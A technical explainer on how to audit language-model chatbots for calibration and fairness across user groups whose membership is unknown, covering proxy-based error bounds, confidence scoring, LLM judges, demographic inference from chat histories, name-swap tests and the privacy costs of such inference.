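| Method | Additional data | Main assumption | Result for the group's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error divided by share | The group's share | None | At most 100% |
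| Worst-case average by score and proxy answer | The group's share and a proxy | Members do no worse than others with the same score and proxy answer | At most 26%, which is wrong |
| Worst-case proxy bound | A proxy and the number of members it misses | The proxy is as accurate in the audited population as in the reference sample | At most 47.5% |
| Random labelled sample | Group labels for about 3,840 people | People who refuse resemble those who answer | About 25% to 35% |
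| Sign-condition bracket | A soft proxy, and labels and outcomes for the same people | The proxy is calibrated and both covariances have the same sign | 22% to 31% |

A random labelled sample is usually the best choice if most people will answer. Even 100 labelled members give a margin of error of about ten points, and the result can reveal a problem as well as rule one out. The bracket makes more sense when the only labels come from another source, such as voter records, and the audited population is too large or too different for those labels to answer the question directly.

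When nobody will supply group labels together with outcomes, the auditor has only the ceiling from overall error and the proxy bound. Both are easy to calculate once a proxy exists, and the lower of the two is valid if the figure for the proxy's error is correct. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, the ceiling alone can certify an error rate of at most 5% only if the model is wrong about no more than one person in a thousand overall.

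## Turning a language model's answers into something that can be audited

Every audit described so far starts from a numerical score and a recorded outcome. A language model writes text, so an auditor first has to choose an outcome that someone can check and a score meant to predict it.

### Scores and outcomes for text

X now stands for the prompt, any context the model had, and the response. Y is 1 if the response has some checkable property, such as being correct, and 0 if it doesn't. The score f estimates the probability that Y is 1 and can come from the language model itself or from a separate reliability predictor.

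A developer can score an answer by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and dividing the probability the model gives to "True" as the next word by the total it gives to "True" and "False". If "True" gets 0.60 and "False" gets 0.15, the score is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, use the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, or ask the same question ten times and count how often the most common answer appears.

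*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared such scores in 23 versions of open models. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen letter was the best calibrated and a stated percentage was the worst. In a smaller test with free-form answers, the average probability of the words had a calibration error of 0.54, because that average mostly reflects how fluent the text is. Scores based on hedges such as "probably" were hardly better, with an error of 0.49.

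Stated confidence also depends on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, none newer than 2025, on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and their chance of being right was 9.6%. For guesses to within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

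This pattern could produce a gap between groups of users even if the model treated every question alike. Suppose three quarters of one group's questions are as hard as the one-year guesses and the rest are as easy as the 20-year ones. The model would be overconfident by about 16 points for that group and underconfident by about 2 points for a group with the opposite mix.

Factual questions help an auditor who has two separate datasets. Whether a response is correct does not depend on who asked for it, so X determines Y and the hidden covariance term is zero. Weighting each response by the exact probability of membership given the full text would then give the group's true bias, as with automatic decisions. But if the proxy uses only a user's name, members may ask harder questions than non-members with the same name, which would make the hidden term nonzero. The worst-case bound does not improve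 in either case.

If a product never shows a confidence score or acts on one, the auditor can skip calibration and apply the bound for other losses to the rate of wrong answers.

### Groups built from prompts and reasoning

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to language models because a confidence score can be right on average but too high for academic citations and too low for state capitals. Plain text doesn't come with groups, so they created them by clustering prompts with similar meanings or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics.

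On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the mean squared error of the True/False score averaged 0.305 across four models. The best correction that used the clusters lowered it to 0.224, but a simple correction with no groups lowered it to 0.228. The original multicalibration algorithm overfitted and lowered the error only to 0.252.

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (October 2026), Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata added groups based on the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four sets of questions and clustered each set into 27 to 42 topics. A larger model read each piece of reasoning, without the question or the correct answer, and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or treated two answers as plausible.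 Each yes-or-no question defined a group of responses, and the usual algorithm corrected the scores on topics and reasoning groups together.

Grouping answers by the model's reasoning revealed errors that cancelled out within a topic. Among 87 computer security answers with topic-corrected scores between 0.70 and 0.80, the average score was 0.76 and 75% were right. But only 50% were right among the 34 where the model's reasoning described several answers as plausible, compared with 91% of the other 53.

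The table gives the mean squared error on held-out questions.

| Groups used to correct the score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

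Most of the improvement comes from correcting all the answers together. Adding reasoning groups to topics lowered the error by a further 4.5% to 15.0%, a useful gain for a method that leaves the language model unchanged.

Calibration within topics was about equally good with or without the reasoning groups. In the worst MMLU topic, the average squared gap between score and accuracy was 0.031 with topics alone and 0.030 with topics and reasoning groups together. Much of that gap may be chance, because the smallest topics could have as few as 41 test answers. With 41 answers, even a perfectly calibrated predictor whose scores were spread over all ten bins would have an average squared gap of about 0.04.

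Correcting the scores on reasoning groups alone also reduced errors within topics. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the worst topic's squared gap fell from 0.436 to 0.192, though correcting on topics directly lowered it to 0.090. Hidden groups of users might benefit similarly if the model's errors for them follow patterns in its reasoning. Fedorova and colleagues had to know each question's topic to check the benefit for topics.

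These predictors need labelled answers from the population that will use them. Qwen3-8B was right on 21% of PopQA questions and 83% of MMLU questions. A predictor fitted on PopQA with both kinds of group did worse on MMLU than no correction, raising the squared error from 0.233 to 0.269. Benchmark questions may be an equally poor guide to what people type into a chatbot.

All the groups in these two papers are sets of texts rather than users, so anyone who has a text can tell which groups it belongs to. Detommaso and colleagues write that groups could also depend on information about the user, provided the developer can determine it in deployment, but that condition fails when group labels are missing.

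A predictor can be calibrated in every topic and still be miscalibrated for a group of users. Suppose it gives a score of 0.80 to a set of medical answers, and 80% of them are right. If members of a group asked a tenth of the questions, and 62% of the answers they received were right, compared with 82% for everyone else, the predictor would pass the audit for that topic but overstate the accuracy of the group's answers by an average of 0.18.

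### Language as a visible group

An auditor can see some features of a text that are related to who the user is, for example its language. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured calibration in eight model families and more than 100 languages. They used human translations of multiple-choice questions, so differences in what speakers of each language tend to ask can't explain the gaps between languages. The table gives calibration errors for six of the families on a version of MMLU in 15 languages.

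| Model family | English | Average of 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 |

These are per-member violations, with each question counting as a member. LLaMA3's error is five times as large outside English. Olmo3 is the only one of the eight models with a larger error in English. Qwen3's gap between English and other languages is much smaller than Qwen2.5's, and its training text covers 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. This suggests that broader training data helps, though the two models differ in other ways.

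The gap also appeared when LLaMA3 wrote its own answers. Averaged over four kinds of score, its calibration error on open-ended questions was 0.18 in English and 0.35 in other languages. On mathematics problems, the errors were 0.15 and 0.30.

Terranova and colleagues also found better calibration in English than in five of the six other languages they tested, with no significant difference for French. Language still predicted calibration after they controlled for accuracy, so differences in accuracy don't fully explain the gap.

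A model can be well calibrated and still get most answers wrong. LLaMA3 answered 27% of the four-option questions in Yoruba correctly, barely better than guessing, but its calibration error was only 0.08 because its confidence was also low.

Weighting each group's error by the group's size could hide most of these failures. If 2% of a chatbot's messages were in Korean, LLaMA3's calibration error of 0.31 on those messages would count as only 0.006.

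A developer can see which language a text is in, and so can correct each language separately. Zhou and colleagues found that one standard adjustment, fitted to all languages at once, slightly raised LLaMA3's average error, from 0.224 to 0.234. They lowered the average error to 0.031 by reading the model's confidence from its intermediate layers instead of its last one, and by choosing the layers and refitting the scores separately for each language.

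Replacing some of the language labels with random ones hardly affected the layer-based method, partly because similar languages use many of the same layers. A repair can therefore work despite wrong group labels that a worst-case bound would count in full.

Language is still only a rough guide to who someone is. Many people write to chatbots in a second language, and a bilingual user can change groups between messages by switching languages.

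### When an automated judge makes mistakes

Someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, and developers often give this job to another language model. Let Ỹ be the judge's verdict and η (eta) the fraction of all answers it mislabels. The bias that the auditor measures in a group is then

E[g(f − Ỹ)] = E[g(f − Y)] + E[g(Y − Ỹ)].

Only mislabelled answers to group members contribute to the last term, so it can't exceed η in size. The same limit holds for calibration error, as it did for the proxy's mistakes. Dividing by the group's share of answers, P(g), gives a shift of up to η/P(g) per member. If the judge mislabels 5% of answers and the group receives 10% of them, the violation could be off by up to 0.50 per member.

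The judge's errors add to the proxy's. If the proxy also misclassifies the group membership of 5% of answers, the bound for this group is at least (0.05 + 0.05)/0.10 = 1 per member, which is vacuous. The square-root version of the bound also needs an allowance for the judge's errors, because a mean squared error computed from the judge's verdicts can be wrong by up to η.

The actual shift is usually smaller than this, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers partly offset each other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula. If the judge accepts a fraction q₁ of correct answers and rejects a fraction q₀ of incorrect ones, and the true accuracy is θ (theta), then

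fraction judged correct = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

In their main example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. A group with a true accuracy of 80% then appears to have 78%, and one with 60% appears to have 66%, so the judge's errors shrink the gap from 20 points to 12. If the model's scores were exactly right for both groups, they would appear in the audit to be 0.02 too high for the first group and 0.06 too low for the second.

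Solving the formula for θ undoes the distortion, provided the auditor knows q₀ and q₁. Lee and colleagues estimate them from answers that people have also labelled. With error rates like these, a 95% interval narrower than 0.10 can take about 200 human labels. Using the same labels to measure accuracy directly may be better. On a benchmark of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat this simpler approach, though one was accurate enough on another benchmark.

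The correction can widen a false gap between groups if the judge makes more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose the model answers correctly 80% of the time for both members of a group and everyone else, but the judge accepts only 80% of the correct answers to members, perhaps because they are in a language it handles badly. The model's accuracy then appears to be 70% for members and 78% for everyone else. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates for everyone else gives 67% and 80%, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 13.

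*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in comparisons between models. The sum q₀ + q₁ − 1 measures a judge's quality and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Applying the same correction to two models could give high confidence that the less accurate one was more accurate. Fiedler didn't test groups of users, but the same algebra applies to them.

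There is reason to expect automated judges to be less accurate for some groups than for others. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, cites earlier evidence that these judges often give middling scores in less common languages. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows the judge's error rates to differ between parts of the data, but this helps only if the auditor can identify those parts.

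*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts when two answers swapped places, but still changed some. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge barely helped, because the runs tend to make the same mistakes. Five votes raised one small judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Without group labels, the auditor can't measure q₀ and q₁ for the hidden group directly. The auditor could treat the judge's mistakes as a loss and use the proxy to bound the group's share of them, but that introduces the proxy's error a second time. The auditor can avoid using the judge by having people label a random sample of answers and auditing only that sample.

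### Counting users or messages

Each benefit claimant in the earlier example made one request. Chatbot users send very different numbers of messages, so a group's share of users can differ from its share of messages.

The derivation of the bound works whether the auditor counts by message or by user, as long as every average in it uses the same count. To count by user, the auditor weights each message by one divided by the number of messages its sender wrote. The auditor must use these weights to compute the group's share, the proxy error, the visible violation and the mean squared error.

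Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 1,000 of whom belong to the group. The proxy misses 200 members and wrongly includes 300 non-members, as in the benefits example. The table assumes that people the proxy misclassifies write as many messages as others in their true group.

| | By user | By message: members send 2, others 8 | By message: members send 8, others 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group share | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.308 |
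| Proxy error | 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Proxy error ÷ share | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.28 |

Whether a proxy is informative depends on how many messages members send. An auditor who measured violations by message but took the share and proxy error from a survey of users would report a minimum bound of 0.50 per member. If members send two messages each, the valid minimum is 1.40, so the audit provides no guarantee.

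An auditor can count by user to answer questions about people, such as what error a typical member faces, or by message to study the typical answer that members receive. Counting by message lets heavy users dominate the result, so a group that gave up on a bad chatbot after two messages would barely count. An auditor concerned with discrimination will therefore usually want to count by user.

Messages from one person also resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. If each user sends eight messages and the correlation between errors on any two of them is 0.2, the variance of the estimated error rate is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 times as large as for independent messages. The earlier target of 384 labelled cases becomes about 920 messages. Fiedler recommends that a bootstrap resample the same unit the study sampled, which here means whole users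 rather than single messages.

### When there is no correct answer

People also ask chatbots for advice, cover letters or help with an argument. These requests have no answer key, so someone has to rate the responses. If the auditor rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the bounds on bias still hold, with f as the predicted rating.

Raters from different groups may use the scale differently. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to rate how confident an AI model seemed in answers with various hedges. On average, Italian speakers placed the model's confidence between 0.47 and 0.69, and Japanese speakers between 0.34 and 0.60. But a language model wrote the hedges separately in each language, so the difference could come from the wording as well as the readers. The study also had no more than ten raters per language.

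Suppose members of a group rate the answers they receive 0.08 lower than other users do. The chatbot may give them worse answers, or they may rate more strictly. An auditor can pay people who state their group to rate the same set of answers. If members of the group still give ratings 0.08 lower, strictness becomes more likely, but those answers could also be less useful to them.

For example, two people, one with dark skin and one with light skin, send the same question about how to tell whether a cut is infected, and both are told that the skin around it turns red. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the answer helps one of them less. X no longer determines Y, and the hidden covariance term is no longer zero. Even a proxy that extracted every clue from the text would give both users the same probability of group membership, and the auditor would have to ask them how well the answer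 worked.

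## Inferring chatbot users' groups from names and conversations

A chatbot company may not know a user's race, age or sex, but it often has months of the user's messages and sometimes a first name. Language models can guess group membership from either. To use these guesses in the worst-case bound, an auditor needs their proxy error, err(ĝ), and a recent study of real chat histories gives enough detail to calculate it.

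### Guessing from a full chat history

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and report their own age, gender and country. They used an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to flag messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed those messages. They then used the same model to guess each user's age, gender and country from the remaining history, starting with the first 5% of the messages and adding 5% at a time. The analysis covered 1,057 users and excluded people with ten or fewer messages.

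The paper scores the guesses by weighted F1, which averages the groups' F1 scores in proportion to their size. A group's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of people assigned to the group who belong there) and recall (the fraction of the group's members whom the model finds). With the full histories, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the largest group. For the median user whom the model eventually classified correctly, 5% of the history was enough to identify country and gender.

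This is good evidence for the paper's own conclusion, that removing explicit statements doesn't make a chat log anonymous. An audit needs more than that. Precision and recall determine the proxy error relative to the group's share:

err(ĝ)/P(g) = (1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision.

The first term counts the members the proxy misses, and the second counts the non-members it includes per group member. The last column of the table gives this ratio, which is the group's lowest per-member bound when F equals the proxy error.

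| Group | Share of users | Recall | Precision | Proxy error | Proxy error ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.659 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.229 | 0.35 |
| Women | 0.341 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.224 | 0.66 |
| Aged 18–24 | 0.368 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.283 | 0.77 |
| Aged 25–34 | 0.401 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.378 | 0.94 |
| Aged 35–44 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.223 | 1.27 |
| Aged 45 or over | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | at least 0.056 | at least 1.00 |
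| India | 0.431 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.077 | 0.18 |
| Brazil | 0.194 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.040 | 0.21 |
| Nigeria | 0.195 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.26 |
| Pakistan | 0.180 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.086 | 0.48 |

The model correctly identified only half of the 360 women. It classified 165 as men and apparently gave no usable answer for about 15 more. These missed women alone put the ratio of proxy errors to group size at 0.50, and about 57 men classified as women raise it to 0.66. The model identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, so the proxy for that group is no better than one that puts nobody in it, and the bound is vacuous. For users aged 35 to 44, the proxy is worse than one that puts nobody in the group.

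Only country has ratios that are mostly below 0.3, and companies need to guess it least because a user's connection or payment details usually reveal it. Even these ratios are several times too high to certify an average error of 0.05 per member.

Weighted F1 can overstate how good a proxy is when most people belong to one group. Of the donors in India, 212 also shared their Google and YouTube histories. Predicting their gender gave a weighted F1 of 0.88 from chats and 0.90 from Google searches, but 174 of them were men, so labelling everyone a man would have scored 0.74. YouTube searches predicted religion better than chats did (0.83 against 0.71), while chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference.

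A company might do better than these figures suggest. Zaman and Garimella tested one open model at length, and a larger model did better in a small comparison, where Llama with 8 billion parameters got gender right for 62% of users and the 70-billion version for 76%. A company would also have the messages that the researchers removed, although these may add little on gender, which was the main subject of only about 1,200 of the 1.24 million donated messages. It would have names too, but it is unclear how much names helped the model in the study. According to the paper's introduction, software removed the names of people and places, but the methods section describes using that software only to count disclosures.

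The donors were crowdworkers from four countries. They were younger, more used to technology and more fluent in English than other people in their countries, and the crowdworking site recorded only two genders. An auditor with a different mix of users would at least have to recalculate the proxy error. For example, if half of the users were women and the model made mistakes at the same rates, the ratio for women would be 0.58.

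### How much a low overall error helps

When the model's mean squared error is below the proxy error, the square-root formula for F applies, and the bound can fall well below the ratios in the table. The next table shows how far it falls for a calibrated model, with the guesses from chat histories as the proxy. Without a proxy, the ceiling is the model's average absolute error over all users divided by the group's share. For a calibrated model, that average error is exactly twice the mean squared error.

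| Mean squared error | Women: F ÷ share | Women: ceiling without a proxy | Aged 45+: F ÷ share | Aged 45+: ceiling without a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The top row is close to current practice. The best corrected confidence scores for Qwen3-8B, the small open model discussed earlier, had mean squared errors between 0.11 and 0.16 on benchmark questions. With errors in that range, the square root lowers the minimum for women from 0.66 to between 0.46 and 0.56, but does not lower it for users aged 45 or over.

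The bounds become informative in the lower rows, but not because of the proxy. Once the mean squared error is below a quarter of the proxy error, the ceiling that ignores the proxy is the lower of the two. Certifying an average error of 0.05 for women through the square root would require a mean squared error of about 0.0013, even if the model had no visible violation in the proxy group. With the ceiling alone, a mean squared error of 0.0085 is enough.

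### Guesses that follow stereotypes

Llama wrote a short explanation before each guess. Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of these explanations and found four recurring assumptions: people who ask technical questions are men, technically skilled people are Western, fluent English speakers are American, and people with contemporary interests are young. For example, Llama placed users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger age brackets. When it guessed a country outside the study, it chose the United States or Britain 91% of the time.

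Stereotyped mistakes don't invalidate the worst-case bound, but they make it unreliable to audit the guessed groups as if they were the real ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of answers wrong for people who ask technical questions and 10% wrong for everyone else, whatever their gender. Half of the women and 90% of the men ask technical questions, so the true error rates are 15% for women and 19% for men. A proxy that classifies every technical user as a man and everyone else as a woman gives 10% for women and 20% for men. Those are the error rates for non-technical and technical users, and the gap between them is 10 points, compared with a true gender gap of 4.

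Guesses from a single conversation are much weaker. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, to guess seven attributes of the user from each conversation in PRISM. This dataset contains conversations between 21 language models and people from 75 countries, who reported their own demographics. Kimi answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 conversations and refused the rest, which were mostly about controversial topics. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage of correct guesses if the model gives every conversation one label.

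| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

For five of the seven attributes, an auditor would make fewer mistakes by ignoring the conversation. The model also guessed the most common groups too often, so it missed many members of the smaller ones. The researchers looked for the same information in two smaller models by training simple classifiers on their internal activations. These classifiers usually did better than chance, but not by enough to be useful proxies.

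Earlier work had reported better results, partly because it used easier material. Neplenbroek and colleagues recount that models infer demographics well from stereotypical cues and from conversations that another language model wrote in character. On realistic conversations, one small Llama model mostly guessed that the user was White unless the user said otherwise. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) also cites research reporting that language models exaggerate racial markers when asked to play a member of a racial group. A developer who tested a proxy on synthetic chats would therefore underestimate the proxy's error.

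### Replaying a chat under another name

A user's name is the other obvious source for a proxy, but a chatbot often doesn't have it. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. If members of a group give their names as often as anyone else, a proxy based only on these names would miss about 85% of the group's chats, even if a name revealed membership perfectly. Its lowest bound would therefore be about 0.85 per member.

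Eloundou and colleagues used names for a different kind of test that doesn't require knowing anyone's group. They took the first message of a real chat and generated some responses as if the user had a typically female name and others as if the user had a typically male one. GPT-4o then compared the responses in pairs without being told which name each response was generated for. It judged whether giving the first response to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

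Some pairs look like stereotypes by accident. Imagine that a request for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, gets each interpretation half of the time whatever the user's name. A quarter of the pairs will then have education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter will have the opposite. The metric subtracts the second rate from the first:

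net rate = P(difference fits the harmful stereotype) − P(difference runs against it).

In this example the net rate is zero, as it should be, because the name made no difference.

They replayed English messages that paying ChatGPT users had written up to January 2024. On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2% when asked to write a story, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, the final stage of training.

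GPT-4o also rated responses from GPT-4o mini on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference by gender or race. This result depends on how reliable GPT-4o's ratings are. On harmful stereotypes, they correlated well with people's ratings for gender (0.86), less well for comparisons of Black and White names (0.67), and poorly for Hispanic and White names (0.34), so the race results deserve less confidence than the gender results.

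OpenAI has since added a harder version of the stereotype test to its safety reporting. The user opens with a greeting that includes a male or female name, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test uses over 600 requests, chosen because GPT-4o mini showed a lot of bias on them, and GPT-4o still grades the responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports scores of 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant, 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant, and finds no statistically meaningful difference between them.

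The published score is the raw result divided by ten, because OpenAI intended the requests to be about ten times harder than ordinary traffic. The raw rate for GPT-5.5 Instant was therefore about 10%. Nobody measured everyday use to get the published score, although dividing by ten makes it look like an estimate for everyday use. Because of how the requests were chosen, the test could also miss any biases a newer model has on requests that GPT-4o mini handled well.

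OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the same test and shows the results in a chart. Neither card gives results by race. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no main section on bias.

### What a name swap leaves out

A name swap holds the message fixed, but real users from different groups send different messages. Let Lₘ(X) be the chatbot's error on message X when the user has a name typical of the group's members, and Lₒ(X) its error on the same message when the user has a name typical of others. If all users had such names and the chatbot saw them, the gap in error between members and others would be

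E[Lₘ(X) | member] − E[Lₒ(X) | other]
= E[Lₘ(X) − Lₒ(X) | member] + (E[Lₒ(X) | member] − E[Lₒ(X) | other]).

The first term on the second line is the effect of the name, and the bracket is the effect of what people ask and how they write. A name swap can measure only the effect of the name.

Suppose a chatbot ignores users' names and answers 20% of hard questions and 4% of easy ones incorrectly. If three quarters of a group's questions are hard, compared with a quarter of everyone else's, its error rate is 16% for the group and 8% for everyone else. Swapping users' names would show no difference. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences in writing style and topic.

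The test also doesn't quite measure the first term, because it averages over messages from all users instead of only messages from the group's members. If a name mattered only for the kinds of request that a small group tends to make, the effect would almost vanish in the average. Researchers also choose names that point clearly to one group. Weeber and colleagues, for instance, used names for which 90% of the North Carolina voters with that name belonged to the group. But many people have names that suggest no group, or the wrong one.

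An audit's results can depend on how the model is told who the user is. Weeber and colleagues compared six methods: a name or an explicit statement, placed either in the user's message or in the developer's instructions, and an earlier conversation written by either a real person or a language model. They put 1,666 questions to seven models and collected over ten million responses. The six methods gave similar results on average, but which groups the models treated differently depended on the method. Explicit statements tended to produce larger differences than subtler cues.

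In one example, Google's Gemma 3 answers yes to a health question when given no information about the user. It also answers yes when given a man's name, but no when given a woman's. When the user states a gender, the answer is no for both men and women. After a real earlier conversation, it is yes for both. An auditor who used only names would report a gender gap that doesn't appear with the other two methods. The real conversations are closest to ordinary use, because a chatbot's input includes the earlier messages whenever a chat goes past its first turn.

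### Topics matter more than demographics

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) placed PRISM conversations before identical questions in several high-stakes applications and found significant bias in every one. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated that evaluation on three open models to measure how large the differences were. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States, and asked the models about salaries, government benefits, medical care, law and politics.

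Many differences between groups were statistically significant but small. Where they were significant, the recommended salaries for the two groups furthest apart differed by $360 on average and at most $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the average gap ranged from 0.75 percentage points for legal advice to 2.5 for benefits, and the largest single gap was 4.9. Between individual conversations, recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 and yes-or-no answers by up to 50 percentage points.

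The best predictor of the advice was the topic of the earlier conversation. Users who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had mentioned a budget or a job search got lower ones. Other links are hard to explain. For example, users who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. The table gives the average difference between two users' salary recommendations from one of the models, Gemma 3 12B.

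| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds about $180 and changing the group adds at most $14.

Topics can still produce gaps between groups, because groups talk about different things. Younger PRISM users discussed job searches more often than older ones, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. But topic seems to explain only part of the gaps. When the researchers added topic to their statistical models, the influence of demographics typically fell by about 14%. PRISM's 22 topic categories are broad, and finer ones might explain more.

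These results concern advice, and most of the questions have no answer key, so a difference between two groups doesn't show that either got worse answers. The final questions were also the same for everyone, so the results leave out the most obvious reason a chatbot might be wrong more often for one group, which is that its members may ask harder questions. Eloundou and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to testing quality, in which GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions less accurately after reading that the user had little education or weak English. But the users in that study were short written profiles, and the questions were the same for all of them.

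For an auditor, the importance of topic is partly good news. A topic is visible in the text, so the auditor can measure the chatbot's error rate on each one without any group labels. If a survey shows how often a group's members ask about each topic, the auditor can combine the two:

group's error rate ≈ sum over topics of (fraction of members' questions on the topic) × (error rate on the topic).

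In the example with hard and easy questions, this gives 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 4% = 16%, the correct figure, without anyone having to guess an individual's group. The estimate is right only if, on the same topic, the chatbot makes errors no more often for members than for others. This would fail if, for example, the chatbot misunderstood members' dialect. Weighted proxies rely on the same assumption, but for names and neighbourhoods instead of topics. Auditors can test it with a small labelled sample.

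### The privacy cost, and a panel that reports its own groups

A proxy accurate enough to certify an average error of 0.05 is a serious threat to privacy. For every 1,000 members of a group, it could miss only about 25 and wrongly include about 25 outsiders. The company would then hold a list of, say, its Muslim or gay users that was 97.5% complete and 97.5% correct, including people who had chosen not to tell it. Making the proxy inaccurate enough to protect these users would make the error bound uninformative.

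Zaman and Garimella describe two harms from this kind of inference. It violates the privacy of people who fit the model's stereotypes, and it assigns a false identity to people who don't, such as a female engineer whom the model classifies as a man. They cite legal scholars who argue that European data protection law gives people rights over the data they supply but very little protection against what a company infers from it. With advertising coming to chatbots, a company that had inferred its users' demographics for an audit would also have a commercial reason to keep that information. Zaman and Garimella had collected their Indian donors' caste but refused to let the model guess it, because they feared legitimizing caste profiling.

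An audit can avoid these problems by asking a panel of users to report their own groups and share their chats. The donated ChatGPT histories are nearly such a panel. Zaman and Garimella discarded the chatbot's responses, but a complete export contains them, and people could check a sample of them for correctness. With eight answers from each donor and the same correlation between one person's answers as before (0.2), the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for the 360 women and 7 for the 59 users aged 45 or over. If the auditor instead guessed the same people's groups from their chats, the bound for women would be at least about 0.46, even with scores as accurate as Qwen3-8B's best, and the bound for the older users would be uninformative.

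PRISM is large enough for some groups too. Its 8,011 conversations come from 1,396 people, so a group that made up 10% of those people would have about 140 members and 800 conversations. With one checked answer from each conversation, the margin would be about 5 points. For a group that made up 2%, it would be about 11 points.

But in most PRISM conversations, participants didn't choose their topics freely. The organisers asked for controversial subjects in 2,438 conversations and for subjects related to the participants' values in another 2,460. In Community Alignment, three quarters of the English conversations began with a prompt from a fixed list. An auditor can use these datasets to compare how a chatbot treats different people in similar conversations. But because answers depend so much on topic, the datasets are a poor guide to the errors those people meet in daily use. To measure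 those errors, the auditor needs panel members to donate chats they had for their own reasons.

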